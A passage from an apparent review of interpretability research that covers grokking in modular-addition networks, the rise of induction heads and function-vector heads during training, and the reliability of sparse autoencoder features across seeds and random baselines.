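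They also tested this explanation by changing the training (level E). The network never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation. In a typical unregularised run, the excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circuit had not formed at all. When they trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs, the network generalised straight away, without a memorising phase. These experiments support the causal explanation much better than the curves do.

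The study of training depended heavily on the study of the finished network. To compute the restricted loss at step 3,000, the researchers needed the five frequencies they had read off the final weights, and a run with another seed would have needed a different set. Nanda and colleagues mention an alternative, which is to compute excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and take the largest value. This gives much the same curves without waiting for a particular run to finish, but an investigator would still have to know that networks solve this task with waves, which was learned from a finished network. The measures also could not predict when the jump would happen, so the early warning is visible only in hindsight, as in most such work.

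The researchers used checkpoints to answer a question about grokking that they could not answer from the final weights, but they learned what to measure by studying the final weights. Anyone who started with the checkpoints would have had thousands of sets of weights and no obvious quantity to plot.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained many small transformers to add modulo 59 and concluded that the transformers did not all use the same algorithm. They gave the name Clock to the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, and Pizza to a new one.

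The Clock and the Pizza both begin with numbers on a circle. The Clock adds the two angles. The Pizza takes the midpoint of the line between the two numbers and works out the answer from the direction of that midpoint. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 4 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and 2 and 8 are at opposite ends of a line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find which line the midpoint is nearest to. The Pizza is named after the wedges on either side of the centre, which look like slices.

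The method breaks down when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The Pizza's score for an answer contains an extra factor that captures this weakness:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The factor approaches zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Networks compensate by using several circles at different frequencies, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

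Both kinds of network answered every test question correctly, so accuracy could not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues told them apart with two measurements of the trained networks that require only level A. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the score responds to small changes in the two inputs' representations. It was 99 per cent in a typical Pizza network and 33 per cent in a typical Clock. Distance irrelevance is low when the score of the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are. It was 0.17 for the Pizza and 0.85 for the Clock.

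To learn what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues had to train more networks. They added a setting that controlled the mix of ordinary attention and a fixed, uniform version. Networks with mostly uniform attention learned the Pizza algorithm and those with mostly ordinary attention learned the Clock, with a sharp transition between the two. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of ordinary attention.

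The two algorithms cover only part of what the networks learned. Of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, 34 per cent passed a strict test for circular representations, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of networks with two to four layers. Many of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these arrangements for future work.

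One Pizza network had a leftover structure similar to the kind that worried Saphra. Besides its three main circles, it had three more that were well suited to correcting the main circles' errors but hardly affected the final predictions. Used alone, these extra circles gave the right answer only 17 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that they formed early in training to compensate for the weakness with opposite numbers, and that weight decay later removed most of their contribution. They did not test this by following the circles through checkpoints. The conjecture may well be right, but the finished network shows only that the circles exist and have little effect.

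### Are there really two algorithms?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions in simpler networks are all versions of one strategy. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets someone recover a number from several remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. They argue that each frequency in the networks similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and that the right answer is the one all the groups share.

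Some of the same researchers later went further, concluding in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally in practice. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together, just before the MLP's nonlinear step. In both networks the activations formed the flat disc expected of a Pizza, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance.

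This reopens the question of how the network of Nanda and colleagues multiplies, because that network used ordinary attention, as a Clock does. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in the first layer are better described as adding a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$, with products appearing only in later layers. Either way, the evidence that the network computes with a few frequencies still holds. The two networks also still differ on Zhong and colleagues' measurements, but the new work challenges the idea that this difference reflects two algorithms. Some of the disagreement is about how different two computations must be to count as different algorithms.

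All of this took place at level A. Researchers had a tiny network, complete access to it and a task they understood perfectly, yet two years later they still disagreed about what the finished network computes. Checkpoints would not obviously settle that disagreement, so a missing training history is not the only thing that makes interpretation hard.

### A closer look at the last phase

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, returned to grokking with a method that follows training from the start and does not need the key frequencies. It breaks the final output for an input $x$ into contributions from every training step $s$ and training example $x_k$:

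$$f_{\text{final}}(x) = f_{\text{initial}}(x) - \sum_{s,k} \phi_s^{\text{test}}(x)\,\phi_s^{\text{train}}(x_k) - \sum_s \phi_s^{\text{test}}(x)\,r_s$$

Here $\phi_s^{\text{train}}$ is the push that an example gave to the weights, $\phi_s^{\text{test}}$ is how strongly the output responds to such a push, and $r_s$ is the push from weight decay. This sum equals the network's output, apart from small numerical errors, whereas TracIn's total only estimates influence. Researchers can also split the sum by layer. The full version requires training data and a record of every training step (levels C and D).

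Eichin and colleagues trained their own modular-addition transformer, which reached full accuracy on unseen pairs at step 1,939. The output layer contributed most to memorisation. The middle layers then developed the circular representation, and in the last phase the input and output layers adjusted to fit it. On this account, the late jump depends on the outer layers learning to use a mechanism that already exists in the middle layers, as well as on the removal of memorised answers.

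Eichin and colleagues acknowledge that the contribution scores do not establish causes, so they also transplanted layers. When they put the attention layer and the first MLP layer of the finished network into an otherwise untrained one, it generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorising phase. This shows that the finished middle layers are enough to make learning fast, but it does not show what held back the original run. A second experiment, which comes closer to explaining that, put the finished network's input and output layers into earlier checkpoints. The checkpoints' predictions improved, while other combinations of layers made them worse. The middle layers of those checkpoints were evidently usable before the outer layers were. This refines the account of the cleanup phase without contradicting Nanda and colleagues' measurements, though it comes from one small network trained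 somewhat differently.

### Grokking and language models

Little of this has yet carried over to the pretraining of language models, the long first stage in which they learn from general text. Language models have no known equivalent of the five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks trained on this task.

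Eichin and colleagues also applied their method to 37 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They did not have its full training data, so they assembled a batch with the same mixture of languages. At each checkpoint, they calculated what one more training step on that batch would do. Early on, most of the improvement came from the MLPs. After about step 60,000, the attention layers and the middle of the network contributed more. These two phases do not correspond to memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, and Eichin and colleagues left open whether their grokking results extend to larger models.

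The conditions for grokking may also be less common in pretraining. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers to add five-digit numbers and saw grokking when they limited the training set to 700 examples, but not when they supplied new examples at every step. Pretraining is usually closer to the second case, because the model sees much of its text only once or a few times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), for example, studies the question directly and looks for ways to monitor the move from memorisation to generalisation without a test set.

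A network can also learn suddenly without grokking. In the five-digit addition task with a constant supply of new examples, the loss on familiar and unfamiliar sums fell together in several abrupt drops as the model learned to produce different digits of the answer.

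## Induction heads and in-context learning

Language models trained on ordinary text also go through a sudden drop in the loss early in training. During this drop, attention heads called induction heads form, and the model gets much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text in the prompt to predict what comes next, without changing its weights. Biderman and colleagues cite this as an example of what researchers can learn by following training step by step. However, researchers discovered the mechanism itself by studying finished models.

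### How an induction head works

If a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict C next. As in the indirect-object circuit, the induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which records at C's position that the previous token was B. At the second B, the induction head matches this record, attends to C and copies it into the prediction.

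The rule works for any tokens, including random ones, so it isn't a stored list of phrases. A one-layer model cannot follow it, because an attention head computes where to attend by comparing two positions, and without a record from an earlier head, nothing at C indicates that B came before it.

In small models without MLPs, an investigator can find this mechanism in the weights without running the model at all (level A). Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, summarise how. An attention head has two separable parts, one that determines where it attends (the query-key circuit) and one that determines what it writes (the output-value circuit). Multiplying out the weights turns each part into a large table of tokens against tokens. In an induction head, the first table scores the current token against the recorded preceding token, and the second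 gives the effect of an attended token on each possible next token. If the head matches and copies, tokens should score highly with themselves in both. For the copying table, Olsson and colleagues calculated

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the table's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches certain mixtures of tokens. The ratio is close to 1 when nearly all of them are positive, which is typical of a table that copies.

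Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research checked the account in a comment published with the paper. He replaced the heads' attention in a two-layer model with idealised rules. An exact "attend to the previous token" rule prevented 99 per cent of the increase in loss that ablating the previous-token head would cause. For the induction head, a simple matching rule prevented about 65 per cent of the increase, and a rule that also matched two tokens in a row added another 10 percentage points, which left about a quarter unexplained.

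GPT-2 seems to have another way to get the same result. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, which the induction head uses to attend to the next position. Nobody could tell from the model's predictions on repeated text which version it uses. The MLPs in larger models made the weights too hard to read in this way, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads in those models by behaviour. They fed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and looked for heads that attend to the token after the previous copy of the current one and raise that token's score.

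### What the checkpoints showed

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, from one-layer networks to a model with 13 billion parameters (level D). They measured in-context learning by comparing the average loss on the 500th token of a text with the average loss on the 50th:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

The score is negative when extra context helps, and a lower score means more in-context learning. In models with at least two layers, the gap between the two losses was below 0.15 early in training. It widened to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about one and a half times the probability it gives the correct 50th. While the gap was widening, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads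 and little in-context learning.

The models' mistakes changed as expected. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they became much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears repeatedly. They became worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Examining only the finished model would have revealed the induction heads and the in-context learning, but not that they arrived together or how quickly. Olsson and colleagues were careful about what the timing proves. They had 200 checkpoints for each small model but only 14 or 15 for each large one, spaced so that the number of training steps doubled each time. The period in which both appeared is about as long as the gap between two of those checkpoints, so the coincidence is much less striking in the large models. The two could also have a common cause. Perhaps the model first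 learns to make heads in different layers work together during this period, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once.

After the window, the in-context learning score is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model predicts every token better. Most of the larger model's advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a text, which the score leaves out because it compares tokens 50 and 500. A constant score therefore doesn't show that the mechanism behind it stayed the same. Olsson and colleagues thought their case was stronger for the transition than for the end of training.

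### The smeared-key experiment

To get beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form (level E). A head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. Normally a key in the first layer describes only its own token. In the "smeared key" models, each head could blend in the key from one position before:

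$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key at position $j$, and each head learns $\sigma(\alpha)$, a number between 0 and 1. The blend lets the key at C contain information about B, so a head no longer needs a previous-token head to supply it.

If induction heads are the main source of in-context learning, modified one-layer models should acquire it, and modified deeper models might acquire it sooner. If they are only one of several sources, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results fitted the first prediction. The modified one-layer model went through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and the modified two-layer model went through it earlier than the unmodified version.

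This is better evidence than the coincidence because the researchers made induction heads easier to form and in-context learning changed as a result. It also weakens the common-cause explanation, since a one-layer model has no layers to coordinate and still gained the ability. But the change also made any other computation that benefits from knowing the preceding token easier. Olsson and colleagues ran the experiment only on models with one or two layers, and concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for greatly improving in-context learning. They accepted that larger models might have other mechanisms, or might switch mechanism later in training.

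### Needed now, or needed to form

Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. The evidence for small models with MLPs was weaker, and they did no ablations on the large models because testing every head at every checkpoint would have taken too much computation. Their method removed a head's output but left later heads attending where they had before, so a previous-token head can look unimportant because its main effect is on where a later head attends.

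*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all the induction heads from finished models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their performance to chance on sequences whose structure they had to pick up from context. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little damage.

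Such a result establishes that the model needs its induction heads now, but not that in-context learning arose because those heads formed. The model might have acquired the ability in some other way and come to rely on these heads later. The opposite mistake is also possible. A head could have been essential while the model was learning and become dispensable afterwards. Ablating it in the finished model would then have no effect, and an investigator would reasonably conclude that it had never mattered.

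Repeating the ablation at each checkpoint can show when a model began to rely on its induction heads. The small attention-only models relied on them from the start of the window to the end of training. To find out whether the ability would have formed without the heads, researchers have to interfere with training. The smeared-key experiment did this by making the heads easier to form, and later researchers have tried more targeted changes.

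### Gradual parts beneath a sudden change

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why induction heads appear so abruptly. They trained two-layer attention-only networks, with eight heads in each layer, on a matching task. Each input had two labelled images of handwritten characters, then a third image of one of those characters, and the network had to give its label. The labels changed randomly from one input to the next, so memorising them didn't help. The network first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen. Its accuracy plateaued at 50 per cent, then rose rapidly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. A training run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop.

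Several heads in the finished network behaved like induction heads, but ablating the strongest one lowered accuracy by only about 1 percentage point, and ablating any other single head made almost no difference. Singh and colleagues then turned off every head in the second layer except one. Accuracy was 98 per cent with only the strongest head left on, and several other heads also did well on their own. Anyone with the final weights could have run both tests and found that the heads were redundant.

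The final weights could not show whether the network had needed the extra heads to learn. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained it again with only one second-layer head active. It still learned the task, whichever head they left on, but took somewhat longer. The extra heads had apparently sped up learning without being necessary for it.

The researchers studied the abruptness by "clamping", their term for forcing one part of the computation to work perfectly from the first step of training. They then watched how the network learned the rest.

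| Part fixed from the start | Part left to learn | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Sudden, over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Sudden, much as before |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Sudden, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then about 50,000 iterations |
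| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three steps interact to produce the sudden change: recording the previous token in a first-layer head, matching, and copying. Earlier researchers had mostly focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy. No run in the table leaves only the first step to be learned, so the evidence that it also develops smoothly is less direct.

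A small calculation shows how gradual parts can add up to a sudden change. Suppose a model has to learn three lists of numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose products must match a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

The starred values are the correct ones. While any two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are still close to zero, changing the third hardly affects the product, so training barely changes it. All three grow slowly until they are large enough for a change in one to affect the product noticeably, and then the loss falls quickly. If $b$ and $c$ are correct from the start, $a$ improves smoothly.

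This example also shows a weakness of measurements made from checkpoints. An investigator could take each checkpoint of a normal run, substitute the correct $b$ and $c$, and measure how good $a$ was by then. The resulting curve would still jump, because $b$ and $c$ slowed the learning of $a$ during that run. Singh and colleagues found the same problem in their network. Their checkpoint measurements correctly showed that copying was quicker to learn, but every part seemed to appear suddenly. They therefore regard progress measures like those Nanda and colleagues used as correlational, even when computing them involves an ablation at every checkpoint.

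Separating the parts also explained some differences in timing. More kinds of character in the training data slowed only the learning of matching, while more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Both changes delayed the induction heads, so the delay alone could not have shown which change caused it.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) started from a simple pattern in the weights of an induction head. They proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the head's emergence. The training time needed for the head to emerge grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would roughly quadruple it. Nobody has shown that so few dimensions can describe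 the process in a full language model.

### From induction heads to function-vector heads

"In-context learning" often means few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", it should answer "slow". Some attention heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers call this representation a function vector, and adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

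Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 finished models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find them, the researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. Then they gave one head $h$ its average output from intact prompts, $\bar{h}$, and measured how much the correct answer $y$ gained:

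$$S_{\text{FV}}(h) = f(\text{shuffled prompt},\ h := \bar{h})[y] - f(\text{shuffled prompt})[y]$$

where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for that answer. The two kinds of head are mostly separate. In seven of the models, the top 2 per cent of heads on one measure did not overlap at all with the top 2 per cent on the other. But heads that scored high on one also tended to score fairly high on the other, which had misled earlier researchers.

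When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads without regard to their overlap with function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell. When they spared the leading function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did no more harm than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still seriously reduced accuracy. On Olsson and colleagues' score, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict came from calling both abilities "in-context learning". Some of it remains, because removing either kind of head hardly changed the score in Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, which fits poorly with the strong effects that Olsson and colleagues had found in small models.

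All of this required only level A. Yin and Steinhardt then examined eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started as induction heads and lost that behaviour as the new one developed. They never saw a head change in the other direction. The only trace of this in the finished model was the mild correlation between the two scores, and nobody could have inferred the order of events from that.

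Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did. The dates are rough because there were only eight checkpoints, but the gap is wide. The heads that few-shot learning depends on most at the end of training therefore probably did not start it. An investigator with only the finished model would attribute few-shot learning to function-vector heads, while one who only matched dates would attribute it to induction heads, and each could be right about a different stage of training.

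Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone, which models replace once the more effective mechanism is available. The conjecture does not explain the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads. They also consider whether the changing heads do both jobs, with the induction behaviour becoming harder to detect as the heads take on more. That explanation fits poorly with the finding that removing function-vector heads harms performance even when those heads show little induction behaviour.

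They suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a way to suppress induction throughout training by masking part of the loss, so that the model gets less reward for copying repeated sequences. If function-vector heads still formed in a model that never had induction heads, induction heads could not be a necessary step towards them, even if function-vector heads regularly form after induction heads in Pythia.

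## Sparse autoencoder features

The indirect-object circuit and the induction mechanism both consist of attention heads, which the architecture already separates. Most of what a language model represents has no such built-in unit. Single neurons are poor substitutes because one neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. To find better units, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small extra network that expresses the model's activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary.

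### How an SAE works

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the hypothesis of superposition, that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, but this causes little interference as long as only a few features are active at a time.

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and calculates a strength $z_j$ for every feature in the dictionary, most of them zero. The decoder adds up the features' directions in those strengths to produce $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original activation:

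$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and $f$ is a function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, that keeps most features off. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. A larger $\lambda$ makes the SAE use fewer and weaker features, but also makes its reconstructions less accurate.

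Suppose that activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three directions: "French" (1, 0), "legal" (0, 1) and "question" (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3.2, 1.6) equals both 2 × French + 2 × question and 3.2 × French + 1.6 × legal. Neither version has any reconstruction error, but the first has a penalty of $4\lambda$ and the second $4.8\lambda$, so training favours the first. A researcher would read the activation as a French question rather than French legal text, but that reading depends on the penalty, since the activation alone fits both.

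Many newer SAEs replace the penalty with a fixed limit. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. After training, researchers work out what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or they have another language model do this.

All of this requires only level A and a large sample of text to run through the model. The text need not be the model's training data. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 on 500 million tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor. The choice of text still matters, because an SAE cannot learn a feature that is never active in its sample.

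### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) made the sparse autoencoder (SAE) method widely known. According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers decomposed the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features. Early SAE studies of small transformers found features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal terms.

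Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. One set of notes on the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, lists three dictionaries with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all for the residual stream at the middle of the model. Another, *Mono Semanticity in Claude 3 Sonnet*, adds that fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and that some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. The larger dictionaries had a higher share of dead features, meaning features that were never active in 10 million tokens.

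Templeton and colleagues tested features by steering the model. They increased one feature's activation inside the SAE and replaced the original residual stream with the decoder's output. The best-known result was Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature increased, which Anthropic briefly made available to the public.

Steering shows that a direction can change what the model writes, but it is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strength. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly, since most of the text that activates the Golden Gate feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Turning the feature up tests only the strong activations that the name already describes.

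SAEs have since become a standard tool. Researchers can download ready-made SAEs for open models from collections such as DeepMind's Gemma Scope. Auditors use SAEs to look for hidden objectives, and a related design, the transcoder, is the basis of attribution graphs. But Korznikov and colleagues list studies from 2025 in which SAEs underperformed in applications or generalised poorly from one task to another. One known failure is feature absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with the letter L" fails to activate on "lion" because the dictionary also has a specific feature for that word. Anyone using the general feature to find words starting with L would miss some.

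### Features in untrained networks

A more basic challenge is that SAEs find plausible features in networks that have learned nothing. Testing a method on a network with random weights is an idea from research on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) found that some methods produced similar maps whether the network had its trained weights or random ones, so those maps cannot be good evidence of what the network learned.

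Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the normal trained version of each model and the four other versions below.

| Version | Difference from the trained model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Re-randomised | Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones | A |
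| Re-randomised except embeddings | The same, but with the learned encodings of tokens left in place | A |
| Step 0 | The model's actual weights before its first training step | D, one checkpoint |
| Noise control | Trained weights, but fresh random noise instead of each token's encoding | A |

Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, wrote an explanation for each of 100 features sampled from each sparse autoencoder (SAE), based on passages that activated the feature. It then received passages with some tokens marked and had to judge, from the explanation alone, whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The feature's interpretability score is the model's accuracy on this task.

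In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped at many layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of random networks about as well as those of trained ones. The gap between trained and random scores was wider in the smallest models, where the random versions scored lower. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who had found in a similar comparison that the scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

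The noise control suggests why random networks do so well. An untrained transformer still gives the same token a consistent encoding each time, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to one particular word. The explanation "active on this word" is easy to write and makes accurate predictions. Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature was tied to single tokens with the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

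where $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the random ones it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way.

Features from trained and random networks differ, but the usual scores miss the difference. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this, and they say that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. They also cite a study of transformers trained on chess games, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A high average score is poor evidence that an SAE has found what the model learned, but it doesn't mean the SAE has failed to find it.

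This control uses only the first checkpoint of the training history, the untrained network. Anyone can re-randomise a finished model instead, but this is an imperfect substitute. On some measures, especially in the larger models, the re-randomised networks resembled the trained model more than the real step-0 weights did, which makes them the stricter control. Heap and colleagues suspect that this is because re-randomising keeps the overall size of the trained weights, which can change greatly during training. Finding out whether a particular feature existed before training still requires the actual starting weights.

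Korznikov and colleagues turned the test around and used a trained model with partly random SAEs. In one baseline they fixed the decoder's directions at random values. In another they did the same to the encoder, and in a third they let each direction move only slightly from its random start. On Gemma 2, these baselines came close to fully trained SAEs:

| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
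| Variance in the activations that the SAE reproduces | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's answers | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third baseline is not fully random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, so up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length could still come from training. The close scores are more surprising for the other two baselines, which had fully frozen parts.

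In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. Each activation had 100 numbers and was built from 3,200 possible features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE each reproduced about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features and the TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent. A good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that the features are the right ones. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, so the method can work under favourable conditions.

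### The same model with a different seed

An SAE starts from random weights too. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much the result depends on its starting weights. They kept the language model, the text and its order the same, and changed only the random seed that set those weights.

Two SAEs may list the same features in a different order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired up the features. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once on the encoders and once on the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if the algorithm matched it to the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

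Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two trained on Llama 3.1 8B, each with 131,000 features, shared only 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35 per cent of the features in each of the nine SAEs appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared features were less interpretable on average, but some had convincing explanations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE responded to short fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might well have had no feature for those citations. If a feature is missing from the dictionary of an SAE like these, that is therefore weak evidence that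 the model lacks it. This is a problem for some researchers, who have hoped to verify claims such as "this model will never lie" by listing every feature in a model.

Earlier studies had found more agreement between training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and other researchers had found that more than 90 per cent of features in GPT-2 were shared. Those SAEs were smaller and used the sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the penalty than with TopK, more with longer training, and less with larger dictionaries. They also note that DeepMind initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope with the same seed. Agreement between those SAEs may partly reflect their shared starting point.

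Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed reply. In their main experiment they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature $i$ in one SAE, they measured how often a similar feature turned up in the other 95:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(e_i, e_j^{(k)}\right) \ge 0.7\right]$$

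Here $e_i$ is the feature's direction, $e_j^{(k)}$ is a direction in the $k$th other SAE, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds. The average was about 0.75. Most features appeared in nearly every SAE, a smaller group appeared in almost none, and few were in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features from the reconstruction and, separately, a quarter as many stable features, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their explanations and in 11 per cent of those for stable features.

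The unstable features were not just noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in each SAE, though each SAE divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several SAEs and built a new SAE from the most stable ones, with almost no loss in reconstruction.

This reduces the problem but does not remove it. The damage tests averaged over ordinary text, so they would barely detect a feature that matters only in rare situations, and an auditor may be looking for such a feature. Stable features also may not be the model's own units, since different SAEs can share a bias. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

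Biderman and colleagues argue that an SAE should not be treated as a proxy for the full model, partly because SAEs trained with different seeds disagree. These differences come from how researchers train the SAE. The language model is identical in every comparison, so its training history would not resolve them.

### Following features through pretraining

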